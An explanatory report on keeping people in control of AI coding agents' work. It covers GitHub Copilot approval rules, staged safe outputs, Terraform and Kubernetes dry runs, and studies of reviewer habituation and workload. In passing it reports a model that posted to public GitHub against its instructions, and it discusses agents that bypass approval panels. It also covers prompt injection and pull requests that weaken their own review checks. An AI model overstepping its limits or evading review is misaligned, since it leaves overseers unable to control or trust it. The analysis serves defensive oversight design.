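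The rule only preserves an approval requirement that the repository already has. A shop owner who works alone, or a team that requires no approvals, can ask Copilot for a change and merge it without anyone else's approval. GitHub's introductory walkthrough ends with the user approving and merging the agent's work.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that as many people understand the change as before. Two people have normally worked through a change when an engineer writes it and a colleague reviews it. If Copilot writes the code, the requester may have written one sentence and glanced at the result, so the colleague could be the only person who has read it properly, even though the number of approvals is the same. A team that wants two readers has to ask the requester to read the diff as well, or require two approvals.

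If a colleague reviews the pull request and asks `@copilot` to rewrite the migration, GitHub lists that colleague as a co-author of the new commits. But GitHub's rule, as worded, applies to the person who asked for the pull request, so the colleague's approval could still count, even though it covers work the colleague requested. It is safest for a third person to approve substantial changes of this kind.

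### When Copilot is also the reviewer

According to GitHub's page on the cloud agent's risks, the agent can't approve or merge a pull request. Other Copilot features can now do both.

Copilot code review usually returns its comments within 30 seconds, and by default they don't count as an approval. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot also submit approvals that count towards the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that every review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, even if approvals are turned off. If Copilot does approve a pull request, new commits cancel the approval, and someone then has to request another review. A few days before this change, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot cloud agent.

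GitHub's guide to the Copilot desktop app describes a function called Agent Merge. Once a user turns it on for a pull request, it fixes whatever is blocking the merge and merges as soon as GitHub allows. The cloud version only fixes failed workflows and merge conflicts, but a user can combine it with auto-merge, which merges a pull request once it meets all requirements.

Suppose the shop has switched on Copilot's approvals and requires one approval per change. An engineer asks the cloud agent for the returns change, marks the draft as ready and turns on auto-merge. The engineer's own approval doesn't count, but Copilot's does, and GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. The change could therefore be merged without a second person having read it, despite the rule against approving one's own request.

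GitHub's own *Application card* tells customers to use Copilot code review "to supplement human reviews, not to replace them", because Copilot can miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and report problems that don't exist. Administrators can reduce the risk by choosing the file paths where Copilot may approve changes. The shop might let it approve corrections to help pages but require a person to approve anything that affects orders. Whether organisations should let some changes through without a second person depends on what could go wrong with each kind of change.

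Teams can write instructions for Copilot's reviews in the repository, such as a list of security checks to apply. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads these instructions from the branch under review, so that programmers can test new ones before merging them. A pull request can therefore change the instructions for its own review. This does little harm while Copilot only comments, but once its approval counts, an author could weaken the checks in the same pull request that needs to pass them. A team that turns on approvals should not let Copilot approve changes to these files or to the workflow files. GitHub also recommends that large organisations set rules to restrict changes to the files that steer agents.

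### Who the author is

When a person asks the Copilot agent to write code, GitHub treats authorship differently for commits, release notes and approvals. Copilot is the author of the commits, and the person who requested them is the co-author. GitHub signs the commits, which confirms that they came from the agent and that nobody has altered them, and each commit message links to the session log. In GitHub's generated release notes, Copilot used to get sole credit. Since June 2026 the requester comes first, as in "by @monalisa with @copilot", according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). For approvals, GitHub treats the requester much like an author.

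These answers are compatible because they serve different needs. Someone tracing a bug wants to know that an agent wrote the line and which prompt led to it, while deciding who may approve the change requires knowing who wanted it.

Naming a responsible person is harder when nobody requested the particular change. Copilot automations start the agent on a schedule or after an event, such as a new issue. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve them. But someone who set up an automation in January may know nothing about a pull request it produces in October. The attribution keeps one person with a stake in the work from approving it and gives the team someone to ask, but the reviewer may still be the first person to think about the change.

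### What auditors require

Companies often justify a second reviewer by pointing to SOC 2 or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Both call for controls over changes, but neither explicitly requires two people to approve every pull request.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls, usually for the benefit of its business customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which call for a company to authorise, test, approve and document changes to its software, among other things. The company chooses its own controls to meet the criteria. If one control is that someone other than the author approves every change, the auditor checks a sample of changes for those approvals. In a Type 2 report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked in practice over a period, often several months to a year.

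Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies, requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting each year. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. The act doesn't mention code review, but auditors ask who can change software that affects the figures in a company's accounts. They are likely to object if one programmer can write a change and put it into production without anyone else noticing. A small company may be able to satisfy them in another way, such as having an independent person check a complete log of changes afterwards.

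Such an audit could cover the returns change if the shop were a listed company. A shorter return period affects how many refunds the shop expects to pay, and that estimate goes into its accounts. Correcting the wording of the help page probably would not matter to the audit.

An agent can write the code under either regime, as long as the company's controls still work. GitHub's treatment of the requester helps, because without it a log could show two names when one person did everything. The logs and signed commits give an auditor more evidence of how the change was made than most human-written code does.

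Copilot's approvals are more doubtful. If a company has told its auditor that a second employee approves each change, an approval from Copilot doesn't meet that description, even if GitHub accepts it. The company could describe a different control, but it would have to show that the new control is effective. It would also have to consider who controls Copilot, because an administrator who can request a change, turn on Copilot's approvals and edit its review instructions may be able to get a change through alone, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

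### Drafts that anyone can read

A draft pull request keeps code out of the main branch, but in a public repository anyone can read the draft's description, diff and comments as soon as the agent opens it. Opening the draft therefore publishes its text, even though the code change is still staged.

A public draft pull request can disclose information that the shop would rather keep private. For example, suppose the shop maintains a public payment plug-in and asks an agent to fix a flaw that lets customers order without paying. The draft would show attackers where the flaw is before any shop using the plug-in could install the fix, so even if a reviewer finds the code excellent, the review might come too late to prevent the damage.

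The branches of a public repository are public, so working on a branch first doesn't keep the agent's work private. Closing the pull request leaves its page visible. Even if someone deletes the branch, other people may have copied the commits, and GitHub may still show them to anyone who has the right address. The owner has to change any password that the agent has published.

Copilot has some protection against such leaks. Its firewall prevents the agent from sending data to unapproved servers, and its secret scanning looks for passwords and keys in new code. But the firewall doesn't block pull requests, because the agent is supposed to use them. Secret scanning looks only for text that resembles credentials, so it would probably miss a customer's name or a description of an unfixed flaw.

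A private issue can also lead to a public pull request, because a user who assigns an issue to Copilot can choose a different repository for the work. GitHub shows a warning if the issue is in a private repository and the chosen one is public. Copilot receives the whole issue, including its comments, and could repeat details from it in the code or the pull request description. The warning rightly appears before the work starts, but at that point the user can't know what Copilot will write.

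An agent with broader access may publish without any such warning. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model designed for long tasks had posted to public GitHub against its instructions.

Anyone can read a draft pull request in a public repository, so the first review has to happen in private. The agent can work in a private copy of the repository or on a programmer's computer, without credentials to push to the public one. A person then reads the diff, the commit messages and the proposed description before publishing them. For security fixes, GitHub offers temporary private forks where maintainers can repair a flaw before disclosing it. Projects that do all their work in public lose some openness when they review privately, and it may not be worth the trouble for an ordinary bug. For a security flaw or anything drawn from private records, someone has to approve the draft pull request before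 it is opened.

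## Dry runs and recorded proposals

Some actions, such as sending an email or opening a draft pull request in a public repository, take effect as soon as an agent performs them. A person can review these actions beforehand through a dry run, which reports what an operation would do without doing it. The three kinds of dry run are simulations, calculated plans and recorded requests.

In a simulation, the system goes through the operation's real steps and stops before the one with a lasting effect. The shop's mail program could look up the recipients of the returns email, fill in each customer's name and check every address, then discard the messages. For a calculated plan, the system compares the current state with the desired one. A program might read the orders table and report that 4,210 orders have no return deadline and that it would give each one 30 days.

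In a recorded request, the agent writes down an action it wants to take, such as sending a certain email to certain people, and a separate program may carry it out later. The advantage is that the agent doesn't need the power to do it itself. The request may turn out to be impossible, though, because nobody has rehearsed or calculated any part of it.

### How GitHub records an agent's requests

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub put into public preview in June 2026, runs agents inside GitHub Actions for jobs such as sorting new issues or updating documentation. Suppose the shop uses it to find help pages that still give the old return period and to create an issue for each one. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets out the steps:

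1. The agent reads the repository with read-only permissions. To create an issue, it calls a tool named `create_issue` and supplies a title and text.
2. A small server next to the agent, called the gateway, checks that the request has the right fields and adds it as a line to a file. It reports success to the agent, although no issue exists yet.
3. After the agent has finished, a separate job downloads the file. This job has permission to write issues, and the agent can't reach its credentials.
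4. The job checks the requests and carries out the ones that pass.

GitHub calls these requests safe outputs. An issue has no number until it is created, so the agent uses a temporary ID, which the job later replaces with the real number. This lets the agent write a second issue that refers to the first.

Before it creates anything, the job checks that the number of requests is within a limit and that the agent has chosen a permitted repository. The default limit is one new issue per run, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. If the agent exceeds the limit for one type of request, the job rejects every request of that type. The job also removes dangerous content from the text and, if the team has listed allowed web domains, removes links to any others.

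These precautions mainly defend against prompt injection. GitHub's *Under the hood* points out that an agent without access to any secrets could still flood a repository with pointless issues or post objectionable links. With safe outputs, an attacker who takes over the agent gets read access and a limited number of requests.

The checks can't determine whether a request makes sense. The specification acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. An issue that tells staff to apply the 14-day period to existing orders would pass because it has the right form and no suspicious links. A person might not see it first either, because the job carries out valid requests without manual approval by default. The specification argues that such approval creates bottlenecks that defeat the purpose of automation.

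### What staged mode shows

A team can replace execution with a preview by adding one line to the workflow's file. The shop's file might look like this, with the settings between the dashes and the agent's instructions below them:

```yaml
---
on: issues
safe-outputs:
  staged: true
  create-issue:
    labels: [returns]
    max: 3
---
# Find outdated return periods
If the issue changes the returns policy, find the help pages that
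still give the old period and create an issue for each one.
```

The agent does its work as usual, but the job creates no issues. Instead, the summary page of the run shows a preview in the format that GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes:

```text
Staged Mode: Issue Creation Preview
The following 1 issue(s) would be performed if staged mode was disabled:

Operation 1: Correct the return period on the help page
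Type: create-issue
Title: Correct the return period on the help page
Body: The page still says 30 days. Change it to 14 days for all orders.
Additional Fields:
- Labels: returns

Preview Summary: 1 operations previewed. No GitHub resources were created.
```

A reviewer who knows the policy can see that "for all orders" is wrong, because existing orders keep their 30 days. The shop can then correct the agent's instructions and try again. The shop can also stage only some types of request, so that the agent posts comments normally but its pull requests appear only as previews.

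GitHub recommends repeating this until the output looks right and then turning staged mode off. But the agent starts over on the next run, and a language model can give different answers to the same request, so the issue that the workflow creates may differ from the one in the preview. Staged mode is good for testing a workflow, but it doesn't let a reviewer approve a particular issue and have GitHub create exactly that one.

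### Why approval differs from permission

GitHub lets people approve individual changes for a narrower set of actions. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced three features for automations that manage issues. The agent gives a reason for each change, rates its confidence as high, medium or low, and can leave the change as a suggestion for a person to accept or decline. The features cover closing issues and changing their labels, types, other fields and assignees, but not pull requests or code.

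The suggestions appear in a panel on the issue. According to GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, a change takes effect as soon as someone accepts it. The reviewer therefore approves the recorded change itself, and the agent does not run again before it takes effect.

A repository's automation level determines which of an agent's changes wait for review. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* lists four levels, from "Full control", where every change waits, to "Full automation", where only changes the agent marks as uncertain wait. At the default level, "Cautious", high-confidence changes take effect without review.

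This saves reviewers time if the agent's ratings are good, but the announcement gives no figures on how often high-confidence changes are right. An agent that has misunderstood the returns policy could close a customer's justified complaint with high confidence.

GitHub's pages also disagree about whether an automation's instructions can override the level. The announcement says that an automation will apply changes directly if its instructions tell it to, but the documentation says that changes below the threshold always wait for approval. Both pages warn that approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change issues can skip the panel and change them directly, for example through GitHub's programming interface.

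Permission is what an agent's credentials allow it to do, while approval is a decision about one proposed change. If an agent has permission to close issues but waits for approval, only its instructions or tools lead it to wait. This is weak protection because models sometimes ignore their instructions, as the reports of file misuse showed.

With safe outputs, the agent has no write permission, so it can't bypass the separate job. It could still rate a bad change as high-confidence, perhaps because of a prompt injection. The shop would come closest to a binding approval by combining a read-only agent with the "Full control" level.

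### What a saved Terraform plan fixes

Engineers had a similar problem with servers long before agents arrived, because one wrong command can delete a database. Many use Terraform, a HashiCorp program that manages infrastructure from files describing what should exist.

Suppose the shop expects many visitors after it sends the returns email, and an agent edits the Terraform files to increase the number of web servers from two to four. The command `terraform plan` reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the files and lists the actions that would make them match. In simplified form, the result is:

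```text
~ web_servers
    size: 2 -> 4
```

HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* distinguishes speculative plans from saved plans. A speculative plan only shows what would happen. Teams often attach one to a pull request, and Terraform calculates a new plan after the merge. A saved plan is a file that `terraform apply` can carry out later.

According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, a saved plan file contains the final set of actions Terraform will take. Terraform applies the file without a confirmation prompt because passing it the file counts as approval, so someone has to review the plan before that step. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends that a person review the saved plan and that the pipeline then apply that same file. The agent could prepare the plan with read-only credentials, and a job it can't control could apply the plan after review, much as with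 safe outputs.

A saved Terraform plan file fixes the actions, the configuration and the input values. Terraform reports an error if someone has upgraded it or its plugins since it made the plan, but it can't verify that the credentials used for planning and applying are for the same account. Some values, such as the address of a new server, remain unknown until Terraform carries out the plan.

Terraform has a limited way to detect that a plan is out of date. It keeps its own record of the infrastructure, called the state, and gives each new version a higher serial number. In reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum, another user explains that a saved plan includes the serial number of the state it came from. If the current state has a different number, Terraform rejects the plan as stale.

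Applying one Terraform plan usually invalidates all others based on the same state, so HashiCorp recommends having only one plan awaiting approval at a time. This could become a bottleneck if several agents propose infrastructure changes at once, because after each approval Terraform has to recalculate the remaining plans and someone has to review them again. Terraform also can't show what has changed between two plans, but a reply in the forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests saving both as text and comparing them.

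### How Kubernetes simulates a change

Kubernetes is a system for running programs on a group of machines. Users send its API server a description of what should run, and the server saves it. Programs called controllers then start and stop software to match the description.

Before saving a description, the Kubernetes server fills in missing values and passes the request through admission controllers, which can alter or reject it. One controller might require every program to have a memory limit. A server-side dry run performs all these steps except saving, and returns the description the server would have saved. This reveals more than a client-side dry run, which only prints what the user's computer would send. An agent that left out the memory limit would find out from the server's reply.

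The server's checks can have side effects. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for its dry-run feature, gives the example of a controller that reduces a team's remaining quota when it checks a request. The developers had to change such controllers to recognise dry runs. Organisations can also add their own admission controllers, and Kubernetes rejects a dry run if one of these hasn't been declared safe for dry runs.

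The reply still differs from what Kubernetes would save. For example, a real request would produce a different random name and creation time, and the server might assign a different network address.

Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change. An agent that can preview a change can therefore also make it, unless the team routes its requests through a program that holds the credentials and forwards only dry runs. Terraform is easier to restrict because read-only credentials can be enough for planning.

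### When the system changes after the preview

A preview can be right when a reviewer reads it and wrong by the time someone acts on it. In the example with the web servers, this could happen within three days:

| Day | What happens | Servers running | Servers in Terraform's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Terraform saves a plan to go from 2 servers to 4, and a reviewer approves it | 2 | 2 |
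| Tuesday | Visitors overload the shop, and an engineer raises the number to 6 on the cloud provider's website | 6 | 2 |
| Wednesday | The pipeline applies Monday's plan, which sets the number to 4 | 4 | 4 |

The reviewer approved adding two servers, but applying the plan removes two when the shop needs them most. The engineer made the change outside Terraform, so the serial number stayed the same and Terraform doesn't reject the plan as stale.

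The remedy is to calculate a new plan immediately before applying it. On Wednesday, the new plan would show a reduction from six servers to four, and a reviewer would probably stop it. But if the pipeline uses Terraform's option to approve new plans automatically, it will remove the two servers without anyone reading the plan. Even with a reviewer, the number of servers could change again between approval and execution.

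HashiCorp also recommends preventing changes outside the Terraform workflow. This would have protected the plan, but the engineer would have had to wait for a pipeline while customers couldn't reach the shop.

Kubernetes can close the remaining gap for a single object. Each object has a version number, and a program can include the number it last read when it sends a change. If someone has altered the object since then, the server rejects the change with a conflict error. If the shop's servers had worked this way, the engineer's correction on Tuesday would have blocked Monday's change. But an unrelated edit to the same object also causes a conflict, which is a nuisance for objects that change often. The check covers only that object, so it wouldn't detect that someone had shrunk the database the servers depend on.

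For the returns email, the agent's request can similarly contain either a fixed list of recipients or only a rule, such as "everyone with an open order". A fixed list misses customers who order after the approval. A rule includes them, but the mail program may also send the email to others the reviewer never saw on the list.

### Effects that the preview leaves out

A dry run covers only what its developers built into it. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from the documentation for Knative, a system that runs on top of Kubernetes, notes that during a dry run no programs start and Knative doesn't contact external systems. If the agent misspells the version of the shop's program that Knative should run, the description can still be valid and pass the dry run. The shop discovers the mistake only when Knative tries to start a version that doesn't exist.

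Staged mode has a similar gap. When an agent asks to start another workflow, the preview shows only that workflow's name and inputs. A reviewer might see `notify-customers` with the input `all` and not realise that the workflow would email everyone who has ever bought from the shop.

The usual remedy is to perform the operation in a test environment, where the program and the other workflow actually run. This would catch the misspelled version. However, the test can miss problems where the environment differs from the real one, and some effects have to stay switched off. If the test environment can't send mail, it may show that the workflow tried to send messages, but not that the real mail provider would block so many at once.

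Each later step could also have its own dry run. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, teams can write custom jobs, such as one that posts a message to a chat service. GitHub passes the staged-mode setting to these jobs, but the job's author has to write the code that skips the real action and prints a preview. If the author forgets, the job could post the message during a preview. Kubernetes handles this more safely by rejecting the dry run when an admission controller hasn't declared support for it, though Kubernetes can't verify the declaration. Neither approach helps if the operation depends on another company's service that offers no dry run.

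### Effects that the reviewer cannot interpret

A preview can also include the effect but present it in a way the reviewer doesn't understand. When an agent asks to upload files, GitHub's staged mode shows their names and sizes. If the agent has made a new `returns-policy.pdf`, the reviewer may see that it is 84 kilobytes but not whether it allows 30 or 14 days for returns on existing orders.

Reviewers can't read a saved Terraform plan until someone converts it to text with `terraform show`. The text can still mislead a reader who doesn't know the notation. For example, `-/+` next to a database means Terraform would delete it and create a new one, so the shop could lose its orders. Sharing the plan file with more reviewers is also risky, because the file stores passwords and other sensitive values unencrypted, even if Terraform hides them on the screen.

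The solution is to show the effect in terms the reviewer can judge. For the uploaded policy, that means opening the PDF. For the Terraform plan, a program could list any deletions at the top in plain words. For the database migration, a program could run the script on a test copy and count the existing orders by the length of their return period. If the agent had set 14 days instead of 30, the owner would see the mistake without reading any code.

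Someone has to write such a display for each kind of change, and it can have errors too. Letting the agent write the summary is risky, because an agent that has misunderstood the policy will probably describe the result as correct. A count taken directly from the database avoids this problem but leaves out detail. The owner can see that something is wrong if 4,209 orders have 30 days and one has 14, but not if two customers' deadlines have been swapped, because the totals don't change.

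## How well people review agents' work

Suppose a colleague receives the faulty returns migration, which gives existing orders 14 days instead of 30, as a pull request. The colleague could read every line and still miss the mistake, because the diff doesn't show what the shop promised earlier customers. The mistake could also be obvious, but the colleague only skims the change after approving thirty of the agent's changes without trouble. Or the colleague could have so many pull requests waiting that the team merges this one without a human review.

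These failures need different remedies. Telling reviewers to concentrate won't help if they lack the information to recognise a fault, and a clearer diff is useless when nobody has time to open it.

How well people review agents' work is hard to measure. Records from GitHub or a company show who approved a change and when, but not whether the change was right. To count the faults reviewers catch, researchers need changes with known faults, which usually requires an experiment.

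### Whether a reviewer can see the fault

People object to some code that passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, with tests that decide whether an agent's solution works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers whether they would merge such solutions. Four maintainers from three of the projects judged 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

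The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do the main task, according to daily.dev's summary of the same name. A maintainer may reject working code for its style or accept a change with an unnoticed fault, so the result isn't a detection rate. Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR mixed in human-written patches known to be good and used the verdicts on these to adjust its estimate. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike on a real pull request, couldn't revise their work after feedback. Newer agents that can respond to comments would probably do better.

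*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more direct test of detection by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. Some revisions were incorrect, and the researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

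A smaller laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, also in that summary, had 28 participants check and repair AI-written code. Telling them where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance. The evidence on labelling code as AI-written is therefore mixed, and a team may gain more by splitting a complicated change into simpler ones than by labelling it.

Reviewers can miss faults even in simple code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with AI reviewers in which each of five short functions contained one planted bug. In one set, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. For example, an aircraft needs maintenance when it reaches a limit on either flying hours or flights, but the function waited until it had reached both. The reviewers' detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much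 they needed to know beyond what was in the code. For instance, they could recognise a flat-rate tax calculation from the arithmetic.

Five functions are too few to give a general rate, and the reviewers were language models. But a person who doesn't know the convention has the same problem. The shop's migration contains this kind of mistake, so a reviewer needs to see the 30-day promise next to the diff, for example in the pull request's description.

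### Whether reviewers become less careful

Users who approve an agent's commands one at a time tend to tire within a single session. Similarly, people who review its pull requests could, over months, begin approving by reflex after seeing many changes that seemed fine. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this habituation in public GitHub projects.

The researchers used a collection of pull requests that five coding agents, including Copilot, Devin and Codex, had submitted to projects with at least 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark). They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these. The group wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025, with a median of 17 per person. For each reviewer, the study compared earlier reviews with later ones:

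| Measure | Earlier | Later | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second half of each person's reviews |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
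| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |

An inline comment is attached to a particular line of code. More than half of the reviews commented without giving a verdict, which GitHub allows, so the low approval rates don't mean that people rejected most of the agents' work. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same. The rise in approval was clear only for Copilot, which had the most reviewers. For the other agents, the data are consistent with no change.

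Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that people who had good reasons to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before.

This argument relies on comments as a measure of how carefully people inspect code, but reviewers write many comments because they found something to correct. If the agents' code improved, a person who read every line as carefully as before would find less to correct, so they would comment less and approve more. The agents did receive updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

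The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, so size doesn't explain why reviewers approved more of them. Reviewers in these projects didn't become more lenient in general either. Approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. But this comparison can't show whether habituation or better agents caused the rise, since either would raise approval of only the agents' work.

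The best evidence for habituation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. A better model should raise approvals for everyone from the day it arrives, whereas habituation should depend on how many reviews a person has done. However, a person's experience and the date always rise together, and with so few reviews per person a statistical model can't reliably separate their effects. Experience also teaches people which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, so its later pull requests may deserve approval more often.

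The longer wait is also ambiguous, because it covers all the time from the opening of the pull request to the submission of the review, including nights, weekends and time in the queue. A reviewer who first looks at a pull request after 13 hours and approves it within a minute has nearly the same wait time as one who starts after 12 hours and reads for an hour.

The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers approved more and wrote less, but not that they let more faults through. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, having a second person check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside the defects found later. The defect figures would help a team judge whether the reviewers' trust is justified. It probably is if approvals rise but defects per change don't.

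### Whether there are enough reviewers

A team can also produce more code than its careful reviewers can handle. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Its developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, so a person worked closely with the tool on many of these changes.

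The company roughly met its target after ten months. Compared with early 2025, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

After the increase in pull requests, reviewers did more work in total but covered a much smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. About half received an approval without a comment throughout. There were 310 later pull requests for every 100 earlier ones. At these rates, people would have commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, while the number that no person reviewed would have risen from about 11 to about 99.

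The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month before and after the increase, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals afterward. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the records don't show how many were careless. Still, a reviewer with the same hours and twice as many pull requests has to spend less time on some of them.

Careful review also remained slow. Among merged pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth had taken more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

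He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the company has made merging easier, and the revert share can fall just because the total number of pull requests grows.

Reverts also miss many faults. If the shop found the wrong deadline on existing orders, it would probably write another migration, which would count as a bug fix. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, according to a model of AI use at its April 2026 level. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired new AI-written code or dealt with old problems. Developers who had just merged an AI-authored change were no more likely to open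 a bug fix than to add another feature, which suggests that new faults weren't the main reason for the increase. However, this check covered only the next 7 or 14 days and couldn't link a fix to the code it repaired.

The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest. At most companies, pull requests will probably increase less and more slowly. But the number of reviewers may also grow more slowly there, so the gap between pull requests and reviewers could still be large.

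### Why the two studies disagree about comments

A study by He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that reviewers' comments on agents' work declined.

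Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Yu and colleagues followed the same reviewers over time and looked only at agents' pull requests, whereas the 9% is the difference between AI-authored and other changes in the same month. Comments on AI-authored code can decline over time and still outnumber comments on other code. The company's trend over time resembles the one on GitHub, since the share of its pull requests with a human comment fell by almost half.

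The studies also counted comments differently. Yu and colleagues counted inline comments per review, while He and colleagues counted all human comments per pull request, which may include the author's replies. If a reviewer sends a change back three times with one comment each time, the first method gives one comment per review and the second gives three per pull request. This difference in counting might matter on GitHub, where Zhong, Noei and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It doesn't explain the 9% at the company, where AI-authored changes went through no more rounds than others.

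People may also have less reason to write comments to an agent. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked reviewers how their communication differs when the author is an AI. Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer, 54 described becoming more direct or doing less mentoring. In answer to a separate question about habits, one reviewer said they now leave a single checklist comment on low-effort AI submissions instead of many inline ones. A reviewer who explains less to an agent may still read its code just as carefully. Most AI-authored changes at the company had a colleague behind them who could learn from the comments, so the comments were probably still worth writing.

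### What reviewers say they check

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough* use the same 239 responses from people in 31 countries, so they don't confirm each other independently. More than three-quarters of the respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. They answered matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored changes:

| Response | Human-authored | AI-authored |
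|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are the usual basis for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is the usual basis for approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| They rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| They block approval if they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

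Respondents inspect tests more often when an AI wrote the code, but fewer of them treat tests as sufficient. This makes sense because the agent often writes the tests too. An agent that thinks the 14-day period applies to existing orders will probably write a test that expects 14 days, so the test will pass despite the mistake.

Rahman and colleagues also asked people to rank eight review activities by how much time they take. For AI-authored changes, people ranked running the code higher and writing feedback lower. If reviewers do work this way, they could leave fewer comments while checking more closely, so a fall in comments is weaker evidence of habituation.

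But respondents were describing their own reviews, which the researchers didn't observe. The survey asked about AI and human authors side by side, which may have encouraged respondents to describe a difference. In Yu and colleagues' data from June 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more often than human-written ones. Respondents may have described the standard they apply when they have time. They also reported using about as many methods overall to check difficult logic in AI-authored changes (2.9 on average) as in human-authored ones (3.0).

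Their caution depended on the kind of change. The survey asked whether they would accept a change without further explanation if its automated tests had passed. For documentation, 85.4% were likely to do so if a person had written it and 66.9% if an AI had. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, the figures were 52.3% for a person and 19.7% for an AI. A diff shows a reviewer that an agent has moved code around, but it is much harder to tell from it whether the program still behaves the same in every case. For security-sensitive code, few would accept a change without an explanation, whether a person or an AI had written it.

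Many respondents also screen AI-authored pull requests before reviewing them. Since these became common in their projects, 77.8% have had more pull requests to review. About two-thirds want an AI-authored change to pass its tests before they look at it. Nearly as many put off pull requests with vague descriptions, and about half put off very large ones or those that change behaviour without adding tests. Another 13.4% review AI-authored pull requests last, which could account for some of the longer waits on GitHub.

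These habits suggest that the shop's agent should submit the returns change as a short pull request that states the rule for existing orders and includes the result of the migration on a test copy. That gives the reviewer something specific to check. If the agent also reorganises the checkout code in the same pull request, the reviewer may postpone the whole review.

### How AI reviewers can help

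An AI reviewer can look at every pull request, which people at He and colleagues' company no longer did. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool that starts several agents on each pull request. They search for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity, but the tool doesn't approve changes. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25.

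Anthropic, which sells the tool, says that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. The second figure presumably includes the tool's own comments, so the rise doesn't show that people reviewed more closely. Anthropic also says that engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, although engineers may ignore a bad finding without marking it. Neither figure measures how many faults the tool missed.

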